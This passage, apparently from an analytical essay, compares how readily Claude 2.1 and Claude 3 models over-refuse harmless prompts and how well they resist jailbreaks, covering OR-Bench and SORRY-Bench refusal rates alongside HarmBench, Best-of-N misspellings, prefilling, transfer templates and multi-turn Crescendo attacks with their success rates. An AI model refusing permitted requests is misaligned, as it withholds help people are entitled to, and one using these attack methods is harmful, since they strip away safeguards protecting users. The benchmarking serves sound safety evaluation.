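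The threshold result is much firmer. Whichever row of the second table is right, Claude 2.1's *c* on the hard subset is between −2.7 and −3.6, lower than that of every later model, so Anthropic certainly made Claude more willing to answer. On the full set, Opus also differs from Sonnet mainly in its threshold. Opus's *d′* is 0.2 lower, but that gap could easily be noise because Sonnet's toxic score is based on two accepted prompts.

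Other companies' models provide examples of a change in threshold with little other change. Between March 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, while its acceptance of toxic prompts rose from 5.3% to 37.9%. Its *d′* barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.45. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, Meta cut refusals from 96.0% to 37.7%, while acceptance of toxic prompts rose from 0.3% to 21.3% and *d′* rose from 1.0 to 1.1. Some of these models were also used to select the hard subset, so the values are approximate.

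Cui and colleagues find the same trade-off across all 32 models. Those that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly avoided this trade-off. It refused nearly as few hard harmless prompts as Llama 3 70B but accepted 3.0% of toxic ones, compared with Llama's 21.3%. Its *d′* of 2.0 is also higher than Claude 2.1's under every assumption in the table. This is strong evidence of improved discrimination in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released three months after Opus, but only suggestive evidence for the Claude 3 models.

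A developer can change how readily Claude refuses without retraining it. When the researchers gave Opus a system prompt telling it to be both helpful and safe, it refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. Anyone who used Claude through a product with such instructions may have found it stricter than the model OR-Bench tested.

### Other tests of direct requests

HELM Safety does not compare the two generations, because Kaiyom and colleagues tested the Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Claude 2.1. On 321 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 and Haiku 0.913, where 1 means that the judges found no harm in any reply. The two models ranked in the opposite order on OR-Bench, where Haiku accepted 0.3% of toxic prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 3.0%. Different subject matter may explain part of this reversal, since acceptance rates this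 low depend heavily on what the test asks about. The HarmBench requests in HELM cover deception, fraud, violence and harassment, while about two-fifths of the toxic prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted on OR-Bench were sexual.

In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, including Claude 2.1, on 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. They trained a small model on human judgements to score the replies, and a reply counted as compliance only if it gave substantial help, with or without disclaimers. The Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 models refused most, complying with fewer than 10% of the instructions. The paper charts the Claude 3 scores without discussing them. The results match OR-Bench's finding that Claude 2.1 was stricter than the Claude 3 models on direct requests, but they don't establish by how much.

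It also shows what some of that strictness consisted of. The first 24 categories cover hate speech and help with crimes, and Claude 2.1 refused almost everything in them. The other 20 contain 200 instructions on subjects that a developer may or may not want to forbid, such as legal advice and the promotion of religious beliefs. Claude 2.1 complied with fewer than 44 of these, since it complied with less than 10% of all 440 instructions. Most of the 56 models answered requests for legal advice, and the average compliance rate in the three most permissive categories was between 74% and 80%. A newer model could answer many more of the 200 and score worse on SORRY-Bench without giving any more help with crimes.

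The two tests are hard to reconcile on sexual content. Xie and colleagues report that Claude models refused nearly all ten requests for advice on adult subjects, on the grounds that discussing such personal matters would be unethical, whereas Opus answered most of OR-Bench's hard but harmless sexual prompts. Ten prompts is a small sample, and models may refuse requests for advice more often than requests for fiction, such as OR-Bench's prompt for a description of a passionate moment between two people in a committed relationship.

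A fourth test, PHTest, handles the debatable prompts more carefully. In *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (2024), An and colleagues generated harmless prompts that sound harmful and labelled the controversial ones separately, so that refusing one need not count as a mistake. They tested 14 models, including Claude 3, and found a trade-off between reducing false refusals and resisting jailbreaks.

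## Comparing HarmBench results across the two generations

OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench used direct requests. Testing whether Claude 3 is easier to jailbreak than Claude 2.1 requires attack success rates (ASRs) for both generations. HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with a standard procedure for attacking models and scoring their replies, reports ASRs for Claude 2.1. Later researchers used its requests to attack Claude 3 models.

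Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built HarmBench because earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups, so nobody could compare attack success rates (ASR) across papers.

### What HarmBench contains

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 in text alone and 110 that come with an image. Of the text requests, 200 are "standard" and stand on their own, such as a request for a program that secretly records keystrokes. Another 100 are "contextual" and ask for something harmful based on a supplied passage of text, and the last 100 ask for copyrighted text. The designers worked from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. Refusing a HarmBench request is therefore nearly always correct, which isn't true of the debatable prompts in SORRY-Bench.

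The contextual requests are probably the most dangerous. One of the researchers searched Google for up to ten minutes per request and found answers to half of 20 requests from AdvBench, but to none of 20 contextual requests from HarmBench.

To score an attack, Mazeika and colleagues send its prompts to a model, let the model write up to 512 tokens, and have a judge decide whether each reply carries out the request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that succeed. For most requests, the judge is a version of the open model Llama 2 13B that the researchers trained on GPT-4's verdicts. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is poor, such as a keylogger with a bug. This makes it easier to compare models of different ability, such as Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, because a weak model doesn't score as safer for trying a task and failing.

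Copyright requests are an exception. For these, the judge checks whether the reply reproduces the original text, and larger models tend to score worse because they have memorized more of it. A comparison of Claude 2.1 with the more capable Opus should leave these requests out.

### Claude 2.0 and 2.1 under HarmBench's attacks

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 kinds of attack on 33 models, including Claude 1, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. They revised the paper on 27 February 2024, six days before Anthropic announced Claude 3, so the original results do not include Claude 3.

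Many of the attacks need access to a model's internal values, which Anthropic doesn't release. That left eight methods for Claude, including the plain request. The table gives the ASR on all 400 text requests and, for Claude 2.1, on the 159 standard requests that HarmBench reserves for final testing.

| Method | How it works | Claude 2.0, 400 requests | Claude 2.1, 400 requests | Claude 2.1, 159 standard requests |
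|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | No attack | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates that people had shared online | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GCG-Transfer | Text optimised against open models, then reused | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| TAP-Transfer | Prompts developed against GPT-4, then reused | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Zero-Shot | Another model writes prompts without feedback | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
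| PAP | Another model adds persuasive arguments | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | Another model revises prompts after seeing the replies | 4.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several lines at once | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Claude 2.1 largely resisted all eight attacks. PAIR, the most successful on the standard requests, worked on 4 of 159 (2.5%), compared with 39.0% against an early version of GPT-4 and 41.5% against GPT-4 Turbo.

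Claude 2.0 and 2.1 have almost the same HarmBench results, as expected of two models with the same base. The largest gap is under PAIR, where 19 requests succeeded against 2.0 and 11 against 2.1. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Results from studies that attacked only Claude 2.0 are a reasonable stand-in for 2.1.

These ASRs are probably too low, for two reasons. To save money, the researchers used Mixtral 8x7B to write prompts for some attacks that normally use stronger models, and they acknowledge that this can weaken the attacks. Anthropic's interface also applied filters that outsiders could not switch off, so the ASRs describe Claude 2.1 together with those filters.

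### Later attacks on Claude 3 with HarmBench requests

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same 159 standard requests, but did not test Claude 2.1, Haiku or Claude 3 Sonnet. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which helped fund the study.

The attack makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sends it repeatedly until the model answers. It needs no access to the model's internals and does not use failed tries to guide later ones. GPT-4o judged each reply using HarmBench's grading instructions, and the researchers then checked by hand every reply it had flagged as harmful. With up to 10,000 tries per request, they got harmful answers to 147 of the 159 requests from Opus (92.5%) and 124 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.0%). They estimated that a run against Opus costs about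 $13 for 100 tries and $1,311 for 10,000.

Drawing the 159 HarmBench requests as text inside images jailbroke Claude 3 Opus on 88% of them within 7,200 attempts. Claude 2.1 accepted only text, so this attack could not be used on it.

Another attack teaches the model an invented code in the prompt and then makes the harmful request in that code, drawing a new code at random for each try. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) reports that this attack had an ASR of 86.3% on HarmBench against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That percentage matches 276 successes out of 320, the number of text requests in HarmBench's full test split, but no whole number of successes out of 159. The attack was therefore probably tested on contextual and copyright requests as well, so its ASR can't be ranked against the 78.0% from Best-of-N, though both are for the same model.

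The table below sets these results beside Claude 2.1's and adds Haiku's HELM Safety score on direct requests.

| Test | Model | Requests | Budget | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, PAIR | Claude 2.1 | 159 | One refined prompt | Trained classifier | 2.5% ASR |
| Best-of-N | Claude 3 Opus | 159 | 10,000 tries | GPT-4o, then people | 92.5% ASR |
| Best-of-N | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 159 | 10,000 tries | GPT-4o, then people | 78.0% ASR |
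| HELM Safety | Claude 3 Haiku | 321 | Direct requests, no attack | Language models | Safety score of 0.913 out of 1 |

### Why subtraction does not work

The first two rows use identical requests but differ in almost everything else, so the 90-point gap between them may not mean that Opus was that much easier to jailbreak than Claude 2.1.

The attacks differ, and a model that resists one may fail badly against another. On these 159 requests, with the same judge, GPT-4 Turbo's ASR was 1.4% for human jailbreaks and 81.8% for TAP-Transfer. Judged on the human jailbreaks alone, it would have seemed about as safe as Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1's low scores under eight methods are good evidence about those eight, but we can't use them to predict how it would have fared against thousands of random misspellings.

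The two studies also count successes differently. HarmBench averages over prompts, while Hughes and colleagues count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. PAP, for example, uses five prompts per request, or 795 for the 159 requests. Its 0.1% success rate on Claude 2.1 means one of the 795 worked. Under the Best-of-N rule, that would be 1 request in 159, or 0.6%.

The effect is much larger with 10,000 tries. Opus complied with 57.9% of requests within 50 tries, so an average try must succeed at least 57.9 ÷ 50, or about 1.2%, of the time. The average must also be below 45%, because prompts that had already worked on Opus worked again 45% of the time when the researchers repeated them. If Hughes and colleagues had averaged over prompts as HarmBench does, Opus's ASR would be between 1.2% and 45%. The lower end is no higher than Claude 2.1's ASR under PAIR.

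#### The judge

Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 600 replies. Their own judge agreed with people 93% of the time, GPT-4 using a grading prompt from an earlier paper agreed 88% of the time, and a search for refusal phrases agreed only 70% of the time. On replies that began by refusing and then complied, the phrase search was right only 45% of the time. The ASR it measured could also change by up to 30% depending on how much text the model was allowed to write. A paper that scored Claude by phrase search could therefore report a quite different ASR from one that used HarmBench's judge, even for identical replies.

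A judge's errors that hardly matter with one try per request become serious with many. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm on a request is about 10% after 100 tries and almost 100% after 10,000. A model that refused every time would then appear to have been jailbroken on almost every request. That is why Hughes and colleagues ignored replies of 50 words or fewer and checked the rest by hand.

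The researchers' checks may have caused a small undercount of successful attacks. The attack stopped at the first reply that GPT-4o flagged. If the researchers later rejected that reply, the request counted as unbroken, although further tries might have succeeded. They say this explains why the curve for Opus flattens at large numbers of tries, so its true attack success rate at 10,000 tries may be above 92.5%.

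The two studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. HarmBench's rules exclude vague or very short answers, while Hughes and colleagues accept any relevant information, even if incomplete, reasoning that an attacker could use a fragment.

#### The requests

Claude 2.1 complied with eight of HarmBench's direct requests (2.0%), three of them contextual and five copyright, and refused all 200 standard requests. Under the Zero-Shot attack, its ASR was also lower on standard requests (0.5%) than on contextual ones (10.2%). The Best-of-N study left out both categories in which Claude 2.1 did worst, so the 2.0% can't be compared directly with Opus's apparently better record below. The comparable figures are in the last column of the HarmBench table above.

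Some requests are also harder to jailbreak than others, whatever the model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests by how many tries each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at between 0.6 and 0.8. A set with more of the hard requests would lower every model's ASR.

#### Settings and system prompts

Like the OR-Bench researchers, Mazeika and colleagues had the models pick the most likely words. Hughes and colleagues allowed random variation, which gives an attacker more chances. This mattered little for Opus, whose ASR fell by only 0.7 points when Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack without it.

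System prompts can matter far more. Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests to Cygnet, a specially protected model from GraySwan, but on 67% after the researchers added their own system prompt. If Anthropic's filters changed in the months between the two teams' tests, that could have had a similar effect.

### What a larger attempt budget does

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Applying this formula to a whole set of requests assumes that every request is equally easy to break, which the Best-of-N results show is false. The 57.9% attack success rate against Opus after 50 tries would correspond to a 1.7% chance per try. The table compares what the formula then predicts for more tries with what Hughes and colleagues found.

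| Tries per request | Opus, if every try had a 1.7% chance | Opus, measured | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 82.2% | 65.8% | 41.2% |
| 250 | 98.7% | 75.2% | 50.0% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 80.1% | 56.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 84.8% | 62.7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92.5% | 78.0% |

The measured ASR rises far more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law,

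−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where *N* is the number of tries and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. For Opus, a curve through the first and last rows of the table has *a* ≈ 2.3 and *b* ≈ 0.37, and it comes within 1.5 points of every measurement in between.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use the same data to explain the slow rise. They found that each request follows the simple formula on its own, but the average departs from it because the requests differ enormously in difficulty.

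Suppose, for example, that half of the requests have a 10% chance of being broken per try and the other half a 0.01% chance, for an average of about 5%. The formula, applied to that average, predicts an ASR of 99% after 100 tries. But attacks would succeed on almost all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, so the ASR would be about 50%. After 10,000 tries it would be 82%, and the remaining failures would all be among the hard requests.

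Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when enough requests have success chances close to zero, and that the distribution of those chances near zero determines *b*. A smaller *b* means more very hard requests and a slower rise in ASR. They support this with an exception, Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every request within the budget. It therefore had no very hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

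This means HarmBench's figures for Claude 2.1 can't be converted into figures for a larger attack budget. Its 2.5% ASR under PAIR could mean that each try had an equal 2.5% chance of success on every request, in which case 100 independent tries would break 92% of the requests. It could also mean that the attack always worked on four requests and never on the other 155, in which case the ASR would stay at 2.5% however often the attacker tried. The second case is much closer to a safe model, but an ASR from a single try can't distinguish the two.

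The gap between two models also depends on the number of attempts. Claude 3 Opus's attack success rate (ASR) was 24 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 50 attempts and 14 points higher at 10,000. Researchers can partly correct for this within a single attack by extrapolating from fewer attempts. From the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points on text requests, though they tended to underestimate it for the models that were easiest to break. There is no curve of ASR against number of attempts for Claude 2.1.

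### A checklist for a like-for-like comparison

A comparison of jailbreak resistance between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 should meet six conditions:

1. It includes at least one model from each generation.
2. Both models face the same harmful requests.
3. Both face the same attack, and the attacker adapts it equally to each.
4. The attempt budget and the rule for counting a success are the same.
5. The same judge scores both, with the same amount of human checking.
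6. The system prompt, filters and randomness settings match, or the researchers show that they don't matter.

| Pair | Conditions met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 and 2.1, HarmBench | 2 to 6 | Sound, but both models are from the older generation |
| Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N | 2 to 6 | Sound, but neither model is from the older generation |
| Claude 2.1 (PAIR) and Opus (Best-of-N) | 1 and 2 | Fails |
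| Claude 2.1 (HarmBench, direct) and Haiku (HELM Safety, direct) | 1 and 3 | Fails |
| Claude 2.1 and Opus, direct requests | 1 to 3, and most of 4 to 6 | Nearly passes, but involves no jailbreak |

The last comparison uses a control experiment from the Best-of-N study, in which Hughes and colleagues sent Opus each of the 159 requests 500 times, unaltered and with random variation turned off. Opus never gave a harmful answer. Claude 2.1 also refused all 159 when Mazeika and colleagues asked directly. The two studies used different judges and numbers of attempts, but this probably hid little, since Opus refused every time. With 159 requests, a true compliance rate of up to about 2% could still go unnoticed in either model. Opus was therefore about as strict as Claude 2.1 on plainly harmful requests, which fits its OR-Bench results outside sexual content.

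Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far fewer of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts than Opus did, yet it was harder to jailbreak at every attack budget. This comparison can't settle the question about Claude 2.1.

No pair that involves a jailbreak meets all six conditions, so comparing the two generations requires a study that ran the same attacks on both.

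## Comparing both generations under the same attacks in one study

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested the same attacks on Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and all three Claude 3 models. They added Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they revised the paper. They used the same 50 harmful requests, judge and limit on tries for every model.

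### How the attacks work

Earlier researchers had picked the 50 requests from AdvBench to be distinct and varied. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored replies by searching for typical refusal phrases, and they read the replies themselves to find models whose replies GPT-4 often misjudged.

Every attack used a template, a fixed piece of text into which the researchers could insert any harmful request. They tuned it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the template alone worked on all 50 requests. On models whose developers reveal the probability of each possible next word, the researchers also ran an automatic search for a suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text that makes an agreeable reply more likely. Anthropic doesn't reveal these probabilities, so they could not run the search on Claude.

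Two methods remained. In the transfer attack, the researchers searched for a suffix on GPT-4 and reused it on Claude with the template. In the prefilling attack, they dropped the suffix and used Anthropic's prefilling feature to begin Claude's reply with the start of a compliant answer. They adjusted the attacks to each model but not to each request.

A restart is a new attempt at the same request, with random variation in the reply. The researchers allowed up to 100 restarts and counted a request as broken if any attempt scored 10. They tested the template both entirely in the user's message and split between the system prompt and the user's message. Their main results give the best score for each model.

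| Model | Transfer attack | Prefilling attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100%, with judge errors |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that Claude 2.1 "appears to be the most robust model in the Claude series." Opus matches it under the transfer attack, but the same attack succeeded on nearly every request against Haiku and Sonnet, the most direct successor to Claude 2.1. The apparent change in resistance to this attack since Claude 2.1 therefore depends on which Claude 3 model is compared.

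Attack success rates varied widely within both generations. The attacks succeeded on every request to Claude 2.0 but on none to Claude 2.1. They succeeded on 54% of requests to Claude Instant 1.2, a cheaper model from the same period. The rates for the three Claude 3 models were 98%, 100% and 0%.

Xie and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, like Claude 2.1, refused almost every direct request in the SORRY-Bench categories covering hate speech and crime. That strictness evidently did not protect it from this attack. The result also limits how far Claude 2.0 can stand in for Claude 2.1, since it does so well for the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues ran but very badly for this one.

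A small update can change a model's resistance in either direction. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a one-shot persuasion attack succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against its update, Fable 5.1. Claude 2.1 resisted at least the transfer attack better than the model it updated, so its score may partly reflect that update rather than the older generation as a whole.

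### What 0 out of 50 can show

An attack that scores 0% on 50 requests may still work on others. If it succeeds on a share *p* of all similar requests, the chance that it fails on all 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval, when *p* is about 7.1%. Claude 2.1 and Opus may therefore have true rates anywhere from 0% to about 7%, and the test could miss a difference of several points between them. By the same reasoning, a score of 50 out of 50 implies a true rate of 93% or more. These margins are far too small to explain the gap between Claude 2.1 and Haiku or Sonnet.

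The 0% scores held after 100 tries at each request, or 5,000 tries per model in each arrangement of the template. If the tries were independent, the average chance of success per try on these requests was below 0.1%. In the Best-of-N study, random misspellings succeeded against Opus on at least 1.2% of tries over the first 50, although on different requests and with a more lenient judge. An attack carefully optimised on GPT-4 apparently worked less well on Opus than random misspellings.

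### The effect of tries and arrangement

The main results hide how much work each model took. This table breaks down the transfer attack by number of tries and arrangement.

| Model | One message, 1 try | One message, 100 tries | Split template, 1 try | Split template, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 2% | 48% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4% | 52% | 68% | 98% |
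| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 82% | 96% | 96% |

If the researchers had sent each request once in a single message, the attack would have succeeded on two of the 50 requests with Haiku, one with Claude 2.0 and none with Claude 2.1. Those scores are too close to rank the models. Haiku's 98-point gap from Claude 2.1 appears only after the researchers split the template and try repeatedly. The attack needed neither step with Sonnet, where it succeeded on 43 requests on the first try in a single message.

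Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried the template without a suffix, and prefilling without the template. The next table compares these with the full attacks. The results are for one try per request, as scored by GPT-4, and every attack that includes the template uses the split arrangement.

| Model | Template alone | Template and suffix | Prefilling alone | Template and prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
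| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 34% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 64% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 36% | 100% |

Claude 2.0's 100% score under the "transfer" attack came almost entirely from the template, which is hand-written text in the system prompt. The suffix added nothing. Anthropic introduced system prompts with Claude 2.1, so the older model may have had less training in handling them, though Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Haiku and Sonnet almost completely resisted the template alone, but adding the suffix raised their transfer scores to almost the same level as Claude 2.0's, so their weakness was different.

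Claude 2.1 and Opus both resisted the template with and without the suffix, but prefilling alone succeeded on 32 of 50 requests for Opus and 8 of 50 for Claude 2.1. Opus and Haiku were the easiest of the six models to break this way. The transfer results alone don't show that Opus had lost most of Claude 2.1's resistance to prefilling.

Refusals usually come in the first few words of a reply, and prefilling lets the attacker write those words. A model that relies on them to refuse may carry on with the answer, however well it understood the request. This could explain why Opus, the most capable Claude 3 model, was no harder to jailbreak with prefilling than Haiku, the least capable, although the study doesn't examine the cause.

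### What 100% everywhere hides

All six models reached 100% under the full prefilling attack, so the final scores can't rank them. The number of tries can.

| Model | GPT-4 judge, 1 try | GPT-4 judge, 10 tries | GPT-4 judge, 100 tries | Phrase search, 1 try | Phrase search, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude 2.1 | 14% | 64% | 100% | 68% | 86% |
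| Claude 3 Haiku | 96% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

By GPT-4's scoring, a single try per request succeeded for 7 requests on Claude 2.1 and 38 on Opus. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 27% for Claude 2.1 and 62% to 87% for Opus, so the difference is too large to be chance. After ten tries per request, the attacks had still failed for 18 requests on Claude 2.1 but for none on any other model. This may not matter to an attacker who can make 100 tries per request, but it matters for judging whether resistance changed between the generations.

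#### Judge errors on Claude 2.1

Claude 2.1's 100% is also the least reliable score in the table. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes gave a 10 to replies from this model that contained nothing harmful. In the two examples they publish, Claude 2.1 copied the outline the template asked for but left the steps empty. The phrase search also counted both as jailbreaks, presumably because neither contains a refusal. Under Xie and colleagues' rules for SORRY-Bench, both would count as refusals, since a reply that agrees to help but supplies nothing useful has not complied.

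The researchers say such errors were rare on other models, but they give no error rate or corrected score for Claude 2.1. Each repeated try gives the judge another chance to count a failed attack as a success, so the true share of requests for which prefilling worked could be well below 100%.

The errors raise Claude 2.1's score much more than the other models' scores, which makes it look less resistant than it is. They therefore can't explain its lead, and correcting them would widen its gap from Claude 3.

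The phrase search gives very different results. With one try, it puts the attack success rate at 68% for Claude 2.1 and 74% for Opus, which makes them look about equal. With prefilling alone and ten tries, it gives 64% for Claude 2.1 and 32% for Haiku, whereas GPT-4 gives 54% and 98%. GPT-4's scores are probably closer to the truth, despite its errors, because phrase searches agree poorly with human labels. They are especially unsuitable for Claude 2.1 because they count an empty outline as a success.

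The researchers ran two further judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama Guard 2, on ten other models but not on any Claude model, so only GPT-4 and the phrase search judged Claude's responses. On those ten models, Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4's 100% every time, and Llama Guard 2 ranged from 86% to 98%. The appendix also gives two phrase-search results for Claude 2.1 after 100 tries, 86% in one place and 80% in another, an unexplained difference of three requests.

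Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the judge and the number of tries can affect a result, even without an attack. They sent harmful requests unchanged to a language model and collected 100 replies to each. A phrase search counted every request as jailbroken, while a language model with stricter grading instructions counted half. In another experiment, changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks.

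The success of prefilling also depends on what accompanies it. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) reports that a fixed opening, used alone, succeeded on as few as 8.26% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and colleagues got 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one try of prefilling alone, and 100% once they added the template. Part of the gap between 8.26% and 36% may come from the two studies' use of different judges. The 100% result came from combining prefilling with one well-tuned template, and other versions of the attack may do much worse.

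### Why a transfer attack may fail

When a transfer attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may just be ill-suited to it. The suffix came from a search on GPT-4, and text that works on GPT-4 may not work on Claude.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two models from other developers mostly resisted their standard template but not attacks better suited to them. The standard template succeeded on none of the 50 requests against GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for that model succeeded on 72%, and on 100% with an automatic search added. Against R2D2, an open model trained to resist one kind of suffix attack, the standard template succeeded on 8% of requests, and on 12% with a suffix search added. A differently structured template succeeded on 90%. If the researchers had stopped at the first attempt, GPT-4o would have looked as safe as Claude 2.1. They report no similar rewrite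 for Claude 2.1 or Opus, so those models' 0% scores come from attacks that nobody had fully adapted to them.

The researchers also conclude that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks, such as HarmBench's, can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. For example, no HarmBench attack succeeded on more than 4.8% of attempts against Claude 2.0, but the template worked on 92% of AdvBench requests on the first try once the researchers put part of it in the system prompt.

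A different transfer attack worked on Opus. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) used the same 50 AdvBench requests. In its method, a model revises a failed prompt until it no longer draws a refusal, then rewrites its own reply to be more harmful. The Claude 3 models resisted the first stage, so the researchers attacked them with prompts that GPT-4 models had already revised. A person rather than a model judged the replies.

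| Model attacked | Prompts from GPT-4 Turbo | Prompts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 94% |

The attack uses at most 13 queries per request. With prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded on 40 of the 50 requests on Opus, while 100 tries with the GPT-4 suffix succeeded on none of them. The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Opus is generally robust to attacks developed on other models.

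Ramesh and colleagues found that Opus was still harder to jailbreak than Sonnet. In one experiment, they replaced the reply that Claude had to improve with a harmless answer, an irrelevant text or a refusal. Sonnet still produced harmful content on 84%, 82% and 60% of requests respectively, and Opus on none. Opus resisted better than Sonnet in both studies, though by very different margins.

Jailbreak prompts become less effective when transferred, even between closely related models. In the same study, prompts that GPT-4 Turbo had revised for itself worked on 92% of requests, while prompts taken from GPT-4 worked on 78%. In the other direction, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 98% to 76%. The experiment didn't include Claude 2.1, so it has no result to compare with that model's 0% under the suffix attack.

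### Attacks spread over several messages

All the attacks so far in this comparison mainly rely on a single prepared prompt. A multi-turn attack starts a conversation with innocent questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one.

Claude 2.1 did much worse against one of these attacks than against the suffix. *Foot In The Door* (2024) breaks a harmful request into smaller steps and leads the model through them. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite its attack success rate on Claude 2.1 as 68%, measured on a different selection of AdvBench requests. That figure can't be compared with any Claude 3 score, because the paper predates Claude 3 and used its own judging instructions. It does show that Claude 2.1's resistance to fixed templates did not extend to every kind of attack.

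Opus had a similar weakness. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) presented the same attacks both as a single prompt and as a conversation. Averaged over all the models tested, the attacks succeeded at similar rates in both formats, 21.0% as single prompts and 24.1% as conversations. But of the attacks that broke Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. These percentages fit 5 and 1 out of 12 successful attacks, so the sample may have been very small. Even so, a study that used only single prompts could have missed many of the attacks that broke Opus.

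Only one multi-turn study in this group covers both generations. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that builds on the model's own earlier answers so that each new request looks like a small step. The researchers tested it by hand on public chat services, including Anthropic's, using ten tasks such as writing recipes for dangerous substances, an extremist manifesto, a profane rant about inflation and a story containing a knife fight.

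Crescendo succeeded on all ten tasks against both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, with at most four attempts per task. This is the closest thing to a matched multi-turn comparison, but we can learn little from it about which model was harder to break. A score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, so the two models' rates could differ by 30 points and still produce these results. Across all seven systems tested, the attack failed on only one of 70 combinations of system and task, which involved a Gemini model, so the tasks were too easy for this attack to rank the systems.

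Other details also weaken the comparison. The researchers didn't specify whether "Claude-2" means 2.0 or 2.1, which matters a great deal because the two responded so differently to Andriushchenko's template. The limit of four attempts understates the effort, because the researchers could reword a refused question and resend it, or start a new conversation where the service didn't allow editing. They didn't record how many messages each model took, which might have shown a difference that doesn't appear in the final scores.

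An automated version of Crescendo could have supplied that information, since it runs the same procedure on many tasks and logs every step. The researchers ran it on Opus but left out Claude 2 because Anthropic had not yet approved their application for API access.

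## Reading the many-shot results

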